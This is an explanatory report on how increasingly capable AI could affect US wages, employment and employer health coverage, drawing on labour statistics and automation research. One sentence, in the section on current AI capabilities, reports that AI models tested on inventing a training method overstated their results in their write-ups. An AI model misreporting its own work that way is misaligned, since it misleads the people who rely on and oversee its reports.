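# If AI Can Do Most Human Work: Income, Jobs and Health Coverage

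## What people get through a job, and what AI that matches them would change

A job is the main source of income for most working-age adults. In the United States it is also the main source of health insurance for people under 65, and the amount of unemployment pay and public pension people can claim depends on their past jobs. Artificial intelligence (AI) can now do part of this paid work, and several companies are trying to build systems that can do all of it. If they succeed, workers could lose their income, insurance and future claims to benefits at the same time. The public programmes that would have to fill the gap get much of their money from taxes on wages.

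### What a job supplies

Pay is the largest part of what people get from a job. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Employer Costs for Employee Compensation* (2026) put the average cost of an hour's work in US private industry at $46.89 in June 2026. Wages and salaries made up $32.82 of that, or 70.0%. The other $14.07 went on benefits, such as health insurance and retirement plans, and on legally required contributions, mainly for Social Security, Medicare and unemployment insurance. Some of that $14.07, such as paid leave, still reaches workers as money.

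Low-paid workers get much less in benefits. In the March edition of *Employer Costs for Employee Compensation* (2026), private employers spent 70 cents an hour on health insurance for workers near the bottom of the wage scale, $3.36 for those in the middle and $6.31 for those near the top. Spending on retirement plans was even more unequal, at 10 cents, 82 cents and $4.20. Benefits also make up a smaller share of the cost of employing a part-time worker, 20.0% compared with 31.5% for a full-time one.

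Workers build up rights to unemployment pay and pensions while employed. Unemployment insurance, funded mostly by taxes on employers, makes temporary payments to people who have lost a job. A claim normally requires recent earnings from an employer, which leaves out many of the self-employed and people who have never held a job. Social Security, the federal pension scheme, calculates a retirement benefit from a person's 35 highest-earning years. Each year short of 35 counts as zero in the average, so a worker who loses a job at 50 and never finds another may still be receiving a smaller pension at 80 as a result.

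Health insurance is unusual among the things Americans get through a job, because most rich countries do not tie it to a particular employer. American employers began to offer formal health coverage during the Second World War, according to *The Shifting Landscape of Employment-Based Health Benefits* (Employee Benefit Research Institute, 2026). The benefit has since become very expensive. *Job-Based Health Plan Costs Rise, With Little Relief in Sight* (Appleby, 2026) reports that a family plan cost an average of $28,303 in 2026, based on an annual employer survey by the health policy organisation KFF. Workers paid $7,471 of that and employers paid the remaining $20,832, which a family loses if it loses the job.

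Many jobs come without health insurance. The Department of Labor's *Health Insurance Coverage Bulletin* (2026) reports that 175.9 million people worked at some point in 2024. Of these, 48% had coverage through their own current employer, 20% were eligible for a plan but had not enrolled, and 32% had no offer of coverage. Many in the last two groups had other insurance, such as through a spouse's job or a public programme, but 21% of the workers with no offer were uninsured all year. About 16 million workers, 10.2% of the workforce, had no insurance at any point in 2025, according to a Center for Economic and Policy Research report summarised in *10% of US workers had no health insurance in 2025* (Emerson, 2026). These workers made up more than 60% of all uninsured Americans.

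People with higher incomes are also much more likely to have insurance through an employer. According to KFF's *What Are the Recent Trends in Employer-Based Health Coverage?* (2026), employer insurance covered 82.5% of people under 65 with incomes of at least four times the poverty line, but only 22.5% of those below twice the poverty line. Someone who loses a well-paid office job will therefore usually lose their health plan, while a low-paid worker may not have had one through work.

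### How many Americans have employer insurance

Published counts of people with health coverage through an employer range from about 154 million to 181 million, mostly because they include different groups of people. The lowest comes from KFF's *Employer Health Benefits 2025 Annual Survey* (2025), which counts only people under 65 and takes its total from a different household survey than the others.

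| People with employer insurance | Whom the count includes | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 154 million | People under 65 | KFF, employer survey |
| 160.1 million | People of any age covered through a current employer in 2024, either their own or a family member's | Department of Labor |
| 165.6 million | People under 65 with employer insurance in March 2025 | KFF, coverage trends |
| 172.0 million | People whose employer plan ranked as their primary coverage for 2024 | Department of Labor |
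| 181.3 million | Everyone with employer insurance at any time in 2024, including through a former employer | Department of Labor |

The top figure corresponds to the 53.8% of the population in the Census Bureau's *Health Insurance Coverage in the United States* for 2024. It includes 17.0 million people on retiree plans and 4.2 million on COBRA, the federal program that lets people keep a former employer's plan for a limited time, usually at their own expense. Neither group would lose its coverage directly if a current job disappeared.

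For questions about job loss, the best number to use is the 160 million people covered through a job. That includes 83.9 million workers who hold a plan in their own name, so each of them covers nearly one other person on average, typically a spouse or child. If 100,000 of these workers were laid off, roughly 190,000 people could lose their coverage, although some of them could join another family member's plan.

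The share of Americans with employer health insurance was falling well before AI became a common concern. EBRI found that employer plans covered close to 70% of Americans under 65 from 1970 to 1989, and 61% in 2024. They are still by far the most common form of coverage in that age group.

### The share of income that goes to workers

The labour share is the part of national income paid to workers. The rest goes to the owners of capital, land and other assets. The most current official US figure covers only nonfarm businesses, which produce about 76% of gross domestic product (GDP). It leaves out farms, government, non-profit institutions and households. In the third quarter of 2026, wages, benefits and employer contributions made up 53.0% of these businesses' output, according to the preliminary estimate in the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026). That is the lowest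 level since the series began in 1947.

In the early 1950s the same share stood at about 65%, according to Hiring Lab, the research arm of the job site Indeed. AI can't explain the whole fall, since most of those seven decades passed before any AI system could do office work. Pay can also rise while the share falls. Over the year to the third quarter of 2026, hourly compensation rose 1.0% after inflation while output per hour rose 2.1%, so workers got more but the owners' portion grew faster.

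The labour share, the portion of national income paid to workers, matters because people who own few assets get their income mainly from work. If machines did most of the work, the economy's output could grow a great deal without those people's incomes growing at all.

### What it would mean for AI to match people

Research on automation usually starts from tasks, which are units of work such as drafting a contract or lifting a patient. A job is a bundle of tasks. Displacement is the loss of a job, or of some of its tasks, to a machine. Software that takes over written notes removes one task from a nurse's job, but it eliminates the job of a medical typist whose work consists of such notes.

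AI exposure is an estimate of the share of an occupation's tasks that AI can do or speed up. If a nurse's work consists of ten tasks and AI could do or speed up four of them, exposure by this count is 40%. It stays at 40% whether the hospital then employs fewer nurses or has the same nurses look after more patients. Exposure scores can therefore be used to identify where AI could change the work, but estimating how many people will lose their jobs requires further evidence.

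Here, artificial general intelligence (AGI) means AI that can do all the economically valuable work people do, given enough computing power. Other definitions exist, but this one is close to common usage in economics. *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, a theoretical study of output and wages, defines AGI as AI that can perform all the tasks humans can. The study treats work as many small tasks that differ in complexity, and assumes that machines can do increasingly complex ones as technology advances.

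The condition about computing power matters because running AI systems takes chips and electricity, which cost money. A system might do a task well and still cost more than the person who does it now. Bureau of Labor Statistics figures give a rough threshold. If an AI system replaces an hour of average private-sector work, the employer saves money only when the computing power and any staff time spent checking the results together cost less than $46.89. For an average hour of part-time work, the threshold is $25.20.

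Those thresholds include benefits, because employers do not buy health insurance for machines. Avoiding that expense gives American employers another reason to automate. An employer's contribution to a family premium does not shrink in proportion to salary, so it adds a larger percentage to the cost of employing someone who earns $50,000 a year than someone who earns $200,000.

Even a cheap and capable system may go unused for years. Firms have to reorganise around it, the law may require a licensed person to sign off, and some customers will want to deal with a human. AGI could therefore exist while most people still had jobs. Forecasters disagree about how long that could last.

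AI in December 2026 does not meet the definition of AGI, but it has advanced a long way in some kinds of work. AI agents, systems that carry out many steps towards a goal with little supervision, often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. AI has also solved famous open problems in mathematics. It is less capable at open-ended work. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, the research group Epoch AI (October 2026) asked two models to invent a training method as good as a recent human one that they had not seen. One achieved 15% of the human method's gain and the other 2%, and their write-ups overstated the results. AI may do worse at such work partly because a computer can check a proof or run a program's tests, whereas judging a research idea or a business plan is slower and less certain. Many jobs contain both sorts of task, and success with proofs and programs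 is weak evidence that AI can do physical work such as lifting a patient.

### Three cases to keep apart

What happens to someone after AI takes their job depends heavily on what other work is available. In the mildest case, limited displacement, AI takes some jobs while other employers keep hiring at wages people can live on. A laid-off worker may have a bad year and may earn less in their next job. Until they start it, they need income and health insurance, which is roughly what unemployment insurance and COBRA offer. The job losses researchers have linked to AI so far are on this scale.

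Mass displacement begins when AI pushes people out of work faster than they can find new jobs. Human labour still has value and employers still have vacancies, but the number of people searching keeps growing, and many use up their temporary benefits before anyone hires them. If one in ten of the workers who hold an employer health plan lost their jobs, about 8.4 million people would be out of work, and the coverage of some 16 million would be at risk. Programmes that cope well with a small, steady number of claims would receive far more of them, just as the wage taxes that help fund them shrank. A deep recession has similar effects, but employers usually start hiring again when it ends, and there is no guarantee that they would if machines had permanently taken over the work.

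In the most extreme case, most paid work ends and human labour is worth little almost everywhere. Some people would presumably still have jobs, and anyone might find an employer at a low enough wage, but that wage might not cover food and rent, because a machine could do the same work for less. Temporary support would make little sense, since there would be no next job for it to lead to. Countries that do not tie insurance to employment would also have a problem if they fund health care and pensions from contributions on wages.

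AGI would make this last case possible but not certain. In *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, wages collapse if the complexity of human tasks has a limit and machines reach it. If there are always enough harder tasks left for people, wages may rise forever. Wages can also fall before machines can do everything, if automation spreads faster than the economy builds the capital that workers use. The end of most paid work and the arrival of AGI could therefore each happen without the other.

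## What earlier automation did to jobs and pay

Machines have taken over human work for more than two centuries, yet most working-age adults in rich countries still have jobs. However, industrial robots appear to have lowered employment in the United States, though not in Germany, and wages in early industrial Britain lagged behind output for decades. People often cite today's employment as a reason to expect that AI will create as many jobs as it removes. Whether earlier automation is a good guide to AI depends on where the new jobs came from.

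### How automation can raise or lower employment

Acemoglu and Restrepo (2019), in *Automation and New Tasks*, explain changes in the demand for workers through three effects. The displacement effect occurs when a machine takes over a task and employers need fewer people to produce the same amount. The productivity effect occurs because the machine also makes production cheaper. Prices can then fall and customers can buy more, so firms need more people for the tasks that machines still cannot do. New tasks may also appear that people do better or more cheaply than machines. Economists call this the reinstatement effect because it brings human labour back into production.

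An example shows how these effects combine. Suppose a furniture industry sells 1,000 chairs a week. Each chair takes ten one-hour tasks, and workers earn $20 an hour for a 40-hour week. The industry needs 250 workers, and a chair costs $200 to make if we ignore wood and rent. Then machines take over four of the ten tasks for $10 per task. People now spend six hours on a chair, and its cost falls to $160.

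If sales stayed at 1,000, the industry would need only 150 workers. The lower price should attract customers, but sales would have to reach 1,667 chairs before the industry needed 250 workers again, which would be a very strong response to a price cut of one fifth. New tasks could also add work, for example if the makers started fitting each chair to its buyer, which takes a person two hours, and buyers liked this enough to pay for it.

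| Chairs sold per week | Workers needed without fitting | Workers needed with fitting |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 150 | 200 |
| 1,300 | 195 | 260 |
| 2,000 | 300 | 400 |

Employment ends up below the original 250 in three of these six cases and above it in the other three.

Other industries may also hire. If the price of a chair falls by as much as the cost of making it does, the buyers of 1,000 chairs save $40,000 a week. If they spent all of it on services that people provide for $20 an hour, they would create 50 jobs, half as many as the machines removed. The chair makers pay another $40,000 a week for the machines. Some of that goes to wages for the people who build and maintain the machines, and some becomes profit.

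The effect on jobs depends heavily on how much cheaper the machine is. At $19 a task, the chair makers would still save money by installing it, and it would still displace 100 workers if sales did not change. But a chair would cost $196, and a 2% discount would hardly increase sales. Economists call this "so-so" automation. It can be worse for workers than a machine that does the same tasks much more cheaply.

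Automating a given share of tasks also displaces a larger proportion of labour when people have fewer tasks left. In the model behind *Robots and Jobs* (Acemoglu and Restrepo, 2020), machines do a share θ of an industry's tasks. If they take over a further share Δθ, the labour needed for a given output falls by Δθ/(1 − θ). Automating 5% of all tasks therefore cuts the labour needed by 5% if people do every task, but by 25% if they do only a fifth of them.

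### Industrial robots in the United States and Germany

Industrial robots are reprogrammable machines that weld, paint, assemble or pack without an operator. They are a good test of the model because they do tasks that factory workers used to do. Between 1993 and 2007, American employers added about one robot per thousand workers, many of them in car plants.

To measure the effect, Acemoglu and Restrepo compared commuting zones, which are local areas where most residents also work. No one had counted the robots in each zone, so they estimated each zone's exposure to robots from its mix of industries and how quickly each industry adopted them. A zone with many car workers had high exposure. Slow sales or another problem in the United States might have affected both robot purchases and hiring, so to reduce that risk, they based the measure on European countries that were ahead of the United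 States in robot adoption.

Between 1990 and 2007, robots lowered the share of people with jobs in an average zone by 0.39 percentage points and wages by 0.77%, compared with a zone with no exposure to robots. That is about six jobs lost per robot. Some of the losses were in shops, construction and personal services, because their customers had less to spend. The most exposed zones had not followed a different trend between 1970 and 1990, and other machinery and information technology had no similar negative effect. Both findings make it more likely that robots caused the losses.

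The estimated national loss is smaller than the local loss because people elsewhere gain from cheaper goods and from the profits. Acemoglu and Restrepo estimate that each additional robot eliminated 3.3 jobs nationally, and that one more robot per thousand workers lowered the share of Americans with jobs by about 0.2 percentage points and wages by about 0.42%. These national estimates are less certain than the local ones because they depend on assumptions about how zones trade with each other.

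The same approach gave a different result in Germany, which installed many more robots relative to the size of its workforce. In *The Adjustment of Labor Markets to Robots*, Dauth, Findeisen and colleagues (2021) studied 402 local labour markets between 1994 and 2014 and found no effect on total employment. Each robot removed about 1.7 manufacturing jobs, but employment outside manufacturing grew by about two jobs per robot. Most of that growth was in firms that provide other businesses with services such as IT, cleaning or security. The estimates are imprecise, so a modest net loss or gain is still possible.

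Dauth and colleagues used German social security records to follow individual workers. They found that robots made people who already worked in a factory more likely to stay with their employer, often in a different and better-paid role. The factories adjusted by hiring fewer young people, and more young people started their careers in services. Workers who had to leave their plant typically lost earnings.

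Labour institutions may partly explain why the two countries differed. Within Germany, displacement was concentrated in areas with weaker unions, and the cost of firing people gives German employers a reason to retrain them. Trade could also have played a part. The growth in service jobs came mainly from areas where carmakers installed robots, and Germany exports a lot of cars. A lower price can win many more customers for a firm that sells worldwide than for one that serves a small market. Neither explanation is proven, but the comparison shows that the same machine can affect employment differently depending on where firms install it.

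### Telephone operators

Robots took over some factory tasks, whereas automatic telephone switching removed almost an entire occupation. In the early 1900s, operators connected calls by plugging wires into a switchboard. By 1920, telephone operator was one of the most common jobs for American women, and the telephone company AT&T was the country's largest employer. Automatic switches let callers make the connection themselves by dialing. Between 1920 and 1940, AT&T installed these switches in exchanges serving over half of the US network.

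The company converted one city at a time, which created a natural experiment. Feigenbaum and Gross (2024), in *Answering the Call of Automation*, used archives, local newspapers and census records to study 2,846 cities with up to 100,000 people, 261 of which had started to convert by 1940. They compared young women before and after the change with young women in similar-sized cities that still relied on operators. After a conversion, the number of women aged 16 to 25 who worked as operators immediately fell by 50% to 80%. These jobs had made up only about 2% of employment in that age group, but turnover was high, so as many as 10% to 15% of women in some cohorts may have lost a possible first job.

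Even so, young women who entered the labour market later were as likely to have a job as those before them. More of them became typists and secretaries, jobs that paid about as well, while others took lower-paid work such as serving food. Feigenbaum and Gross found no evidence that young women's wages fell overall, though wage data from the period are limited. Women who were already operators did worse and were less likely to have a job at all a decade later.

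Feigenbaum and Gross conclude that employers found new work for young women once more of them were looking for jobs. This is the reinstatement effect from the task model. Most of the extra secretarial jobs appeared in industries that had not employed secretaries before. Cheaper telephone calls cannot explain why employment held up, because the new switches raised productivity only slightly. The reinstatement effect was weaker in cities that depended on manufacturing and in those where the Great Depression had reduced demand. In those cities, job losses seem to have outweighed gains.

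### Jobs that did not exist in 1940

*New Frontiers* (Autor, Chin and colleagues, 2024) estimates that roughly 60% of American employment in 2018 was in job titles that had appeared since 1940. The share was 74% among professionals and 46% in production work. The estimate uses an index of about 35,000 titles with which the Census Bureau classifies people's descriptions of their jobs. The bureau adds a title once enough people report it. "Airplane designer" entered the index in 1950, "artificial intelligence specialist" in 2000 and "sommelier" in 2010.

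As the last of these suggests, a new title does not always mean a new activity. Restaurants employed people to choose and serve wine long before 2010. Many titles describe a specialism within an older occupation, and some of the people who hold them would have jobs even if the specialism had never developed.

The 60% is also approximate, because the Census Bureau does not publish how many people hold each title. If 10 of the 200 titles in an occupation were new, the researchers assumed that 5% of its workers held a new one. They could test this assumption with the 1940 census, which preserves people's own descriptions of their jobs. Occupations with a larger share of new titles did have a larger share of workers in those titles, but the increase was less than one for one, so the estimate may be too high. *What Makes New Work Different from More Work?* (Autor, Chin and colleagues, 2026), by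 the same team, adds that new occupations take time to fill and sometimes disappear, which the method ignores.

Automation does not seem to have produced the new job titles. Autor and colleagues used the text of US patents to distinguish two kinds of invention. Some automate tasks that workers do, as a mail-processing machine does. Others improve or extend what an occupation provides, as a more efficient solar power system does for electricians who install solar panels. New titles and additional jobs appeared in occupations with many inventions of the second kind. Inventions that automated tasks reduced an occupation's employment and did not lead to new titles. Both kinds appeared over the same decades, so it is easy to credit automation with jobs that other inventions created.

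New work can also come from higher demand. During the Second World War, the American government paid for a huge expansion of research and manufacturing, which created many new specialisms, according to MIT's *Technology usually creates jobs for young, skilled workers*. Ageing populations and rising incomes have also created new kinds of work in personal services.

Some evidence suggests that the balance has become less favourable to workers. Autor and colleagues found that automation reduced employment in the affected occupations more strongly after 1980 than before, while the positive effect of other inventions did not grow. They warn that their measures are too rough for a firm conclusion, but Acemoglu and Restrepo reached a similar view using industry data. They attribute slower employment growth in the three decades before their 2019 study to automation replacing workers in existing tasks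 faster, new tasks for workers emerging more slowly, and slower productivity growth.

New jobs have also shifted away from the middle of the pay scale. From 1940 to 1980, many were middle-paid jobs in factories and offices. Since then, most have been either professional or low-paid service jobs, and people without a college education have mainly found the low-paid ones.

Even when total employment recovers, the people who lose their jobs may not be the ones who get the new work. In census and survey data from 1940, 1950 and 2011–2023, Autor and colleagues found that people in new work were younger and better educated than other workers, even within the same occupation and industry. They also earned more. This pay advantage is about four times as large for new work linked to technology as for other new work, according to an MIT summary of the study. It fades as more people learn the skill.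 An independent study described in NBER's *New Work, New Technologies, and the Skill Premium* also found this pattern.

### When wages lag behind output

People can keep their jobs and still get little of what machines add to the economy. The best-known example is early industrial Britain. Average real wages in England stagnated from about 1800 to 1840 while productivity rose sharply, according to an article from the American Academy in Berlin. The economic historian Robert Allen calls this period "Engels' pause", after Friedrich Engels, who wrote about the poverty of English workers in the 1840s.

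Historians disagree about how bad the lag was. Real wages are earnings divided by the cost of living, and the surviving records of rents, food prices and unemployment are patchy. Allen and Charles Feinstein found little improvement before the 1840s, while Gregory Clark, who used different price data, found larger gains. Historians agree more widely that wages rose substantially later in the century.

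They also disagree about the cause. Britain was at war with France for most of the period up to 1815, its population grew quickly, and after the war it restricted grain imports, which kept bread expensive. Any of these could have held down living standards without new machines. Allen gives technology a larger role. He argues that mechanisation raised the demand for capital, so profits grew first, and wages caught up once owners had reinvested enough of them. If he is right, the British case suggests that the benefits of a new technology can take a generation or more to reach workers. If war and population growth were the main causes, it is much weaker evidence about AI.

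Wages can rise even when owners take a larger share of output. The average hourly wage equals output per hour multiplied by the labour share, so workers who produce $100 an hour and receive 65% earn $65. If automation raises output to $110 an hour and lowers their share to 60%, their wage rises to $66. If output rises only to $105 and their share still falls to 60%, their wage drops to $63.

The fall in labour's share of income seems to have raised American wages on balance. Autor and Kausik (2026), in *Resolving the automation paradox*, estimate that it accounted for about 16% of US real wage growth between 1954 and 2019, because the accompanying rise in output more than made up for workers' smaller share. They think a further fall would raise average wages in the United States and the eleven other rich countries they studied.

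This result assumes competitive markets. If the share fell because large firms used their power to pay less or charge more, workers would lose. The US estimate also comes from a period when machines and workers mostly complemented each other, so more machinery made labour more valuable. The estimate may not apply if AI can replace people in most of their tasks. A higher average wage also would not help someone whose occupation had disappeared.

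### Whether new jobs will always appear

In 1891, the British economist David Schloss attacked the belief that there is a fixed amount of work to do. He called it the theory of the "Lump of Labour", and economists have treated it as a fallacy ever since. They usually argue that machines make people richer, richer people want to buy more, and someone has to produce what they buy.

The last step is the weak one, because the producer could be another machine. Autor and colleagues point out that even if the total amount of work has no limit, demand for human work can fall simply because machines do the work more cheaply. In 1983, the economist Wassily Leontief compared workers to farm horses. After tractors arrived, people still wanted food and farms produced more of it than ever, but the farms no longer needed horses.

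New tasks therefore create jobs for people only while people can do them better or more cheaply than machines. In the furniture example, fitting chairs to their buyers raised employment from 195 to 260 at sales of 1,300. If a machine could also do the fitting for less than a worker's wage, employment would stay at 195 no matter how popular the service became. The young women who could no longer become telephone operators found work as typists because a telephone switch could not type, and a welding robot could not do the security and cleaning jobs that grew in Germany. AI is different because one system can already write, program and answer customers, and it may be able to do many new office tasks as soon as they appear.

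A common reply to forecasts of mass job loss is that earlier ones were wrong. Around 1930, John Maynard Keynes predicted that automation would cause "technological unemployment". In the 1980s, Wassily Leontief doubted that new industries could employ everyone who wanted a job. Acemoglu and Restrepo note that neither prediction has come true. Hardly anyone in 1940 could have imagined a cybersecurity analyst, and we are probably no better at guessing which jobs people will have in 2100.

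This is a good answer to anyone who expects mass unemployment merely because they cannot think of any new jobs, though it does not answer the argument about cost. Leontief was wrong about the following decades, but computers then could do only a small part of what people could, so most new tasks still went to humans. The more general AI becomes, the less reassurance we can take from that experience, because machines may also do the new jobs, even those as hard to imagine now as cybersecurity was in 1940.

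The studies of robots and telephone operators give good reason to expect new jobs while AI remains much worse than people at many tasks. They are weak evidence about mass displacement, because neither robots nor automatic telephone switching took over many kinds of work at once. They cannot show what would happen if machines could do every task, because that has never happened.

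## What AI has done to employment so far

By the end of 2026, AI had not caused mass unemployment in the United States. The unemployment rate was 4.0% in November, and economists who looked for widespread job losses in payroll records did not find them. They did find that employers had hired fewer young people in the occupations most exposed to AI, though they disagree about how much of that change AI explains. Because displacement has been limited and someone who misses out on one job can still look for another, we can infer little from this evidence about what would happen if AI could do most work.

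### The job market in November 2026

US employers cut 6,000 jobs in November, according to Rainey (2026), in *US Economy Lost Jobs in November, Unemployment Rate Dropped to 4%*. Economists had expected a gain of about 90,000. The government may well revise the November figure, since its revisions are often larger than 6,000. It has lowered its September estimate from an initial 60,000 new jobs to 3,000, according to Brown (2026), in *U.S. economy surprisingly shed 6,000 jobs in November*.

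The unemployment rate nevertheless fell from 4.1% to 4.0%. The number of jobs and the unemployment rate can move in different directions because the government gets the first from employers and the second from a survey of households. The labour force, meaning everyone who has a job or is looking for one, also shrank by 178,000. One month's change may not mean much, since the labour force grew by 421,000 the month before (Bureau of Labor Statistics, 2026). Over the past year, however, it shrank by 1 million.

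A year earlier, unemployment stood at 4.6%, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *The Employment Situation* (2025). The rate then fell to 4.0%, but a rough calculation from these figures suggests that the number of people with jobs hardly changed. By this estimate, the number of unemployed people fell by about 1.1 million, nearly as much as the labour force did.

The unemployment rate is the number of unemployed people divided by the labour force. People without a job generally count as unemployed only if they have looked for one in the previous four weeks. The rate can therefore stay low after workers lose their jobs if they don't look for new ones. The table starts from the October 2026 figures and shows what would happen if AI displaced 1 million workers, depending on what they did next.

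| What the displaced workers do | People with jobs | Unemployed people | Unemployment rate | Share of people aged 16 and over with jobs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No displacement (actual figures) | 163.6 million | 7.1 million | 4.1% | 59.3% |
| All look for work | 162.6 million | 8.1 million | 4.7% | 59.0% |
| All stop looking | 162.6 million | 7.1 million | 4.2% | 59.0% |
| All find other jobs | 163.6 million | 7.1 million | 4.1% | 59.3% |

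If a million workers lost their jobs and stopped looking for new ones, the unemployment rate would hardly rise. It would not rise at all if they found other jobs, even at half the pay.

The shrinking labour force does not prove that AI is displacing workers, because national totals cannot separate AI's effect from other causes. People also leave the labour force to retire, study or care for relatives, and fewer immigrants are joining it. Brown reports that, according to economic policymakers, the economy may now need far fewer new jobs than before to keep unemployment low.

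Overall employment figures can hide a large change in one group of workers. SIEPR, an economic policy institute at Stanford University, notes that AI could be disrupting some kinds of work without obviously affecting these figures. It points to some evidence that AI may be reducing demand for young office workers.

### Young workers in exposed occupations

The best-known evidence of such a change comes from Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen's *Canaries in the Coal Mine* (2026), which they first released in August 2025 and revised a year later. They used records from ADP, a payroll company whose clients employ more than 26 million Americans. Their main sample follows the same firms from January 2021 to June 2026 and includes 3.5 to 5 million full-time workers each month. They sorted occupations into five groups by AI exposure and measured how employment in each group had changed since November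 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT.

The study found no economy-wide displacement. Employment grew by about 6% in the whole sample and by about 4% in the group most exposed to AI. But among workers aged 22 to 25, employment fell by about 11% in the two most exposed groups and grew by about 10% in the other three.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues summarise this as a 19% gap. If both sets of occupations had employed 100 young people in 2022, the more exposed set would now employ 89 and the less exposed set 110. Since 89 is 19% less than 110, employment in the more exposed set is 19% lower than if it had kept pace with the less exposed set. Nearly half of the gap comes from growth in the less exposed occupations, so it does not mean that 19% of young workers lost their jobs.

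The comparison removes anything that affects all young workers equally, such as a general slowdown in hiring. Employment of people aged 35 to 49 in the two most exposed groups of occupations grew by about 10%, so employers had not stopped needing those occupations altogether. A dashboard that the Stanford Digital Economy Lab updates every month shows the same pattern in software development and customer service, where employment fell among the youngest workers and grew among older ones. Employment grew among young home health aides, whose work AI can do little of.

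The 19% and the 13% in the 2025 version of the study are different measures, though news reports often compare them. The 13% came from a statistical model that adjusted for changes affecting a whole firm. On the simpler measure the researchers now use, the gap was 15% in July 2025, so it has grown by four percentage points in about a year.

The gap comes mainly from reduced hiring. Workers leave jobs, and they leave this age group when they turn 26, so employment in it falls unless employers keep hiring. Since 2022, hiring and departures have both fallen in exposed and less exposed occupations. Among young workers, departures fell at least as much in the most exposed jobs as in the least exposed, which is the opposite of what a wave of layoffs would cause, while hiring fell further in the exposed jobs. German factories adjusted to robots similarly, keeping their workers and recruiting fewer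 young people.

Layoffs may still play some part. Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite a study of California unemployment insurance claims that found suggestive evidence of higher layoff rates among college-educated workers in occupations exposed to AI.

One possible reason for the difference between age groups is that AI is better at what people learn from books than at what they learn on the job. A new programmer knows the language and the standard methods, which are also in the textbooks and code used to train AI models. An experienced programmer also knows why the company's system crashed last year and which customers are likely to complain about a change. Consistent with this idea, employment of young workers grew more slowly in occupations that rely on formal knowledge, while employment of experienced workers grew faster in occupations that rely on skills learned on the job. The pattern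 for young workers is not statistically significant once the researchers account for how many people in each occupation have degrees.

The effect of AI on employment also seems to depend on how people use it. Anthropic publishes estimates of how often people hand its AI model, Claude, a whole task and how often they work on the task with it. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that young workers' employment fell in occupations where people tend to hand tasks over, but found no similar decline where people mostly worked with the model. Employment growth was about 10 percentage points lower in occupations one standard deviation higher on the measure of handing tasks over.

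### How much of the gap AI explains

Brynjolfsson and colleagues do not claim that AI caused the whole gap. Exposed occupations differ from others in many ways, some of which could also have reduced hiring.

Adjusting for education changes the results the most. Occupations more exposed to AI employ many more graduates, and in the least exposed group, graduates make up no more than 35% of the workforce in any occupation. Without adjustments, young workers' employment grew 18 percentage points less in the most exposed group than in the least exposed. Accounting for the share of graduates cuts this gap to 9 points. In another version of the sample, the gap falls from 19 points to 6, which is too small to distinguish from chance.

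The pandemic disrupted schools and universities, so employers may have found recent graduates less well prepared. In that case, the smaller estimate, which adjusts for education, is closer to AI's effect. But if AI replaces formal knowledge, the adjustment removes part of the effect that the researchers want to measure. The gap also appears in occupations where fewer than 30% of workers have degrees, so education probably does not explain all of it. Still, the evidence is compatible with an AI effect of half the unadjusted size or less.

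Some of the decline also came too early for ChatGPT to have caused it. During the pandemic, young workers in the most exposed occupations gained about 13 percentage points relative to those in the least exposed. They began to lose that advantage after mid-2020, and it was gone by November 2022, when ChatGPT was released. They then fell behind by about another 17 points. A simple return to normal after the pandemic would have stopped in 2022, but whatever started the decline may have continued to drive it afterwards.

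In OPB's *Many recent grads say AI is making it harder* (2026), the economist David Deming dates the decline in junior hiring to about six months before ChatGPT and thinks remote work is a more likely cause than AI. OPB also describes a New York Fed analysis, which found that AI did not explain the rise in young graduates' unemployment and that companies were less likely to hire recent graduates for jobs that can be done remotely. One plausible reason is that beginners are harder to train when their colleagues work from home.

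Many jobs suit both remote work and AI, so their effects on employment are hard to separate. Brynjolfsson and colleagues looked at jobs that are hard to do from home, such as bank teller and receptionist, and found that employment of young workers still grew more slowly in the jobs more exposed to AI. Other researchers, who used online professional profiles and job advertisements, found that the link with AI became much weaker once they accounted for remote work. The studies may disagree because they used different data, but no one has resolved the disagreement.

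Government records show that the decline in hiring extends beyond ADP's clients. *You're (not) Hired* (Tucker, 2026) tracked the employment of workers aged 22 to 24 by industry and state. In the fifth of industry-state groups most exposed to AI, their employment fell by 12% over the ten quarters after ChatGPT's release, mainly because employers hired fewer of them. However, hiring began to fall immediately, which weakens the case that AI was the cause, because few employers could have reorganised their work around a chatbot within weeks. According to the Stanford dashboard, the decline in exposed occupations becomes statistically significant only in 2024 under the widest set of adjustments, and other factors probably drove the earlier part.

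The size of the gap nationwide is also uncertain. The ADP sample contains many large firms and few very small ones, and some young people may have found work at small or new firms outside it. Between 2022 and 2024, the difference in young workers' employment growth between the most and least exposed occupations was 13 percentage points in the ADP sample. In the American Community Survey, a large government survey of households, it was only 2 points and could have been zero. The two estimates are close for professional services, information and finance, at 23 and 21 points. They differ mainly in education, health and public administration, partly because the Census Bureau changed how it weights the survey.

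Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen give another reason for caution in *No Widespread Displacement* (2026), their summary of the revision. After they improved their data processing, the estimates that adjust for firm-wide changes in hiring became more sensitive to the choice of method.

However, the gap kept growing after interest rates peaked, so expensive borrowing is unlikely to be the main cause. Employment of young workers in the most exposed occupations also fell most steeply in the states where people use Claude most, by about 19%, although those states may have more technology firms or differ in other ways.

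AI has probably reduced hiring of young people in some office occupations, especially since 2024. The evidence does not show that AI accounts for the full 19%, or that the figure applies to the whole economy.

### Unemployment among recent graduates

If employers are hiring fewer young people for office jobs, unemployment among recent graduates might rise. Fairlie and Wu (2026), in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, looked for such a rise in the household survey used to calculate the official unemployment rate. They studied people aged 22 to 25 who had a bachelor's degree and were no longer in education. They focused on June, July and August, when many new graduates start looking for work and unemployment in this group is nearly two percentage points higher than in the rest of the year.

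Unemployment among recent college graduates was 7.3% in summer 2026, according to TechSpot's *The AI job apocalypse hasn't hit recent college grads* (2026). It had been 6.3% in 2022 and 7.8% in 2024, so the 2026 rate was not unusual. Fairlie and Wu also counted graduates who wanted a job but were not actively looking, which added nearly two percentage points, but they still found no statistically significant increase in 2026. Unemployment among recent graduates also did not rise significantly compared with older graduates or with young people who had no degree.

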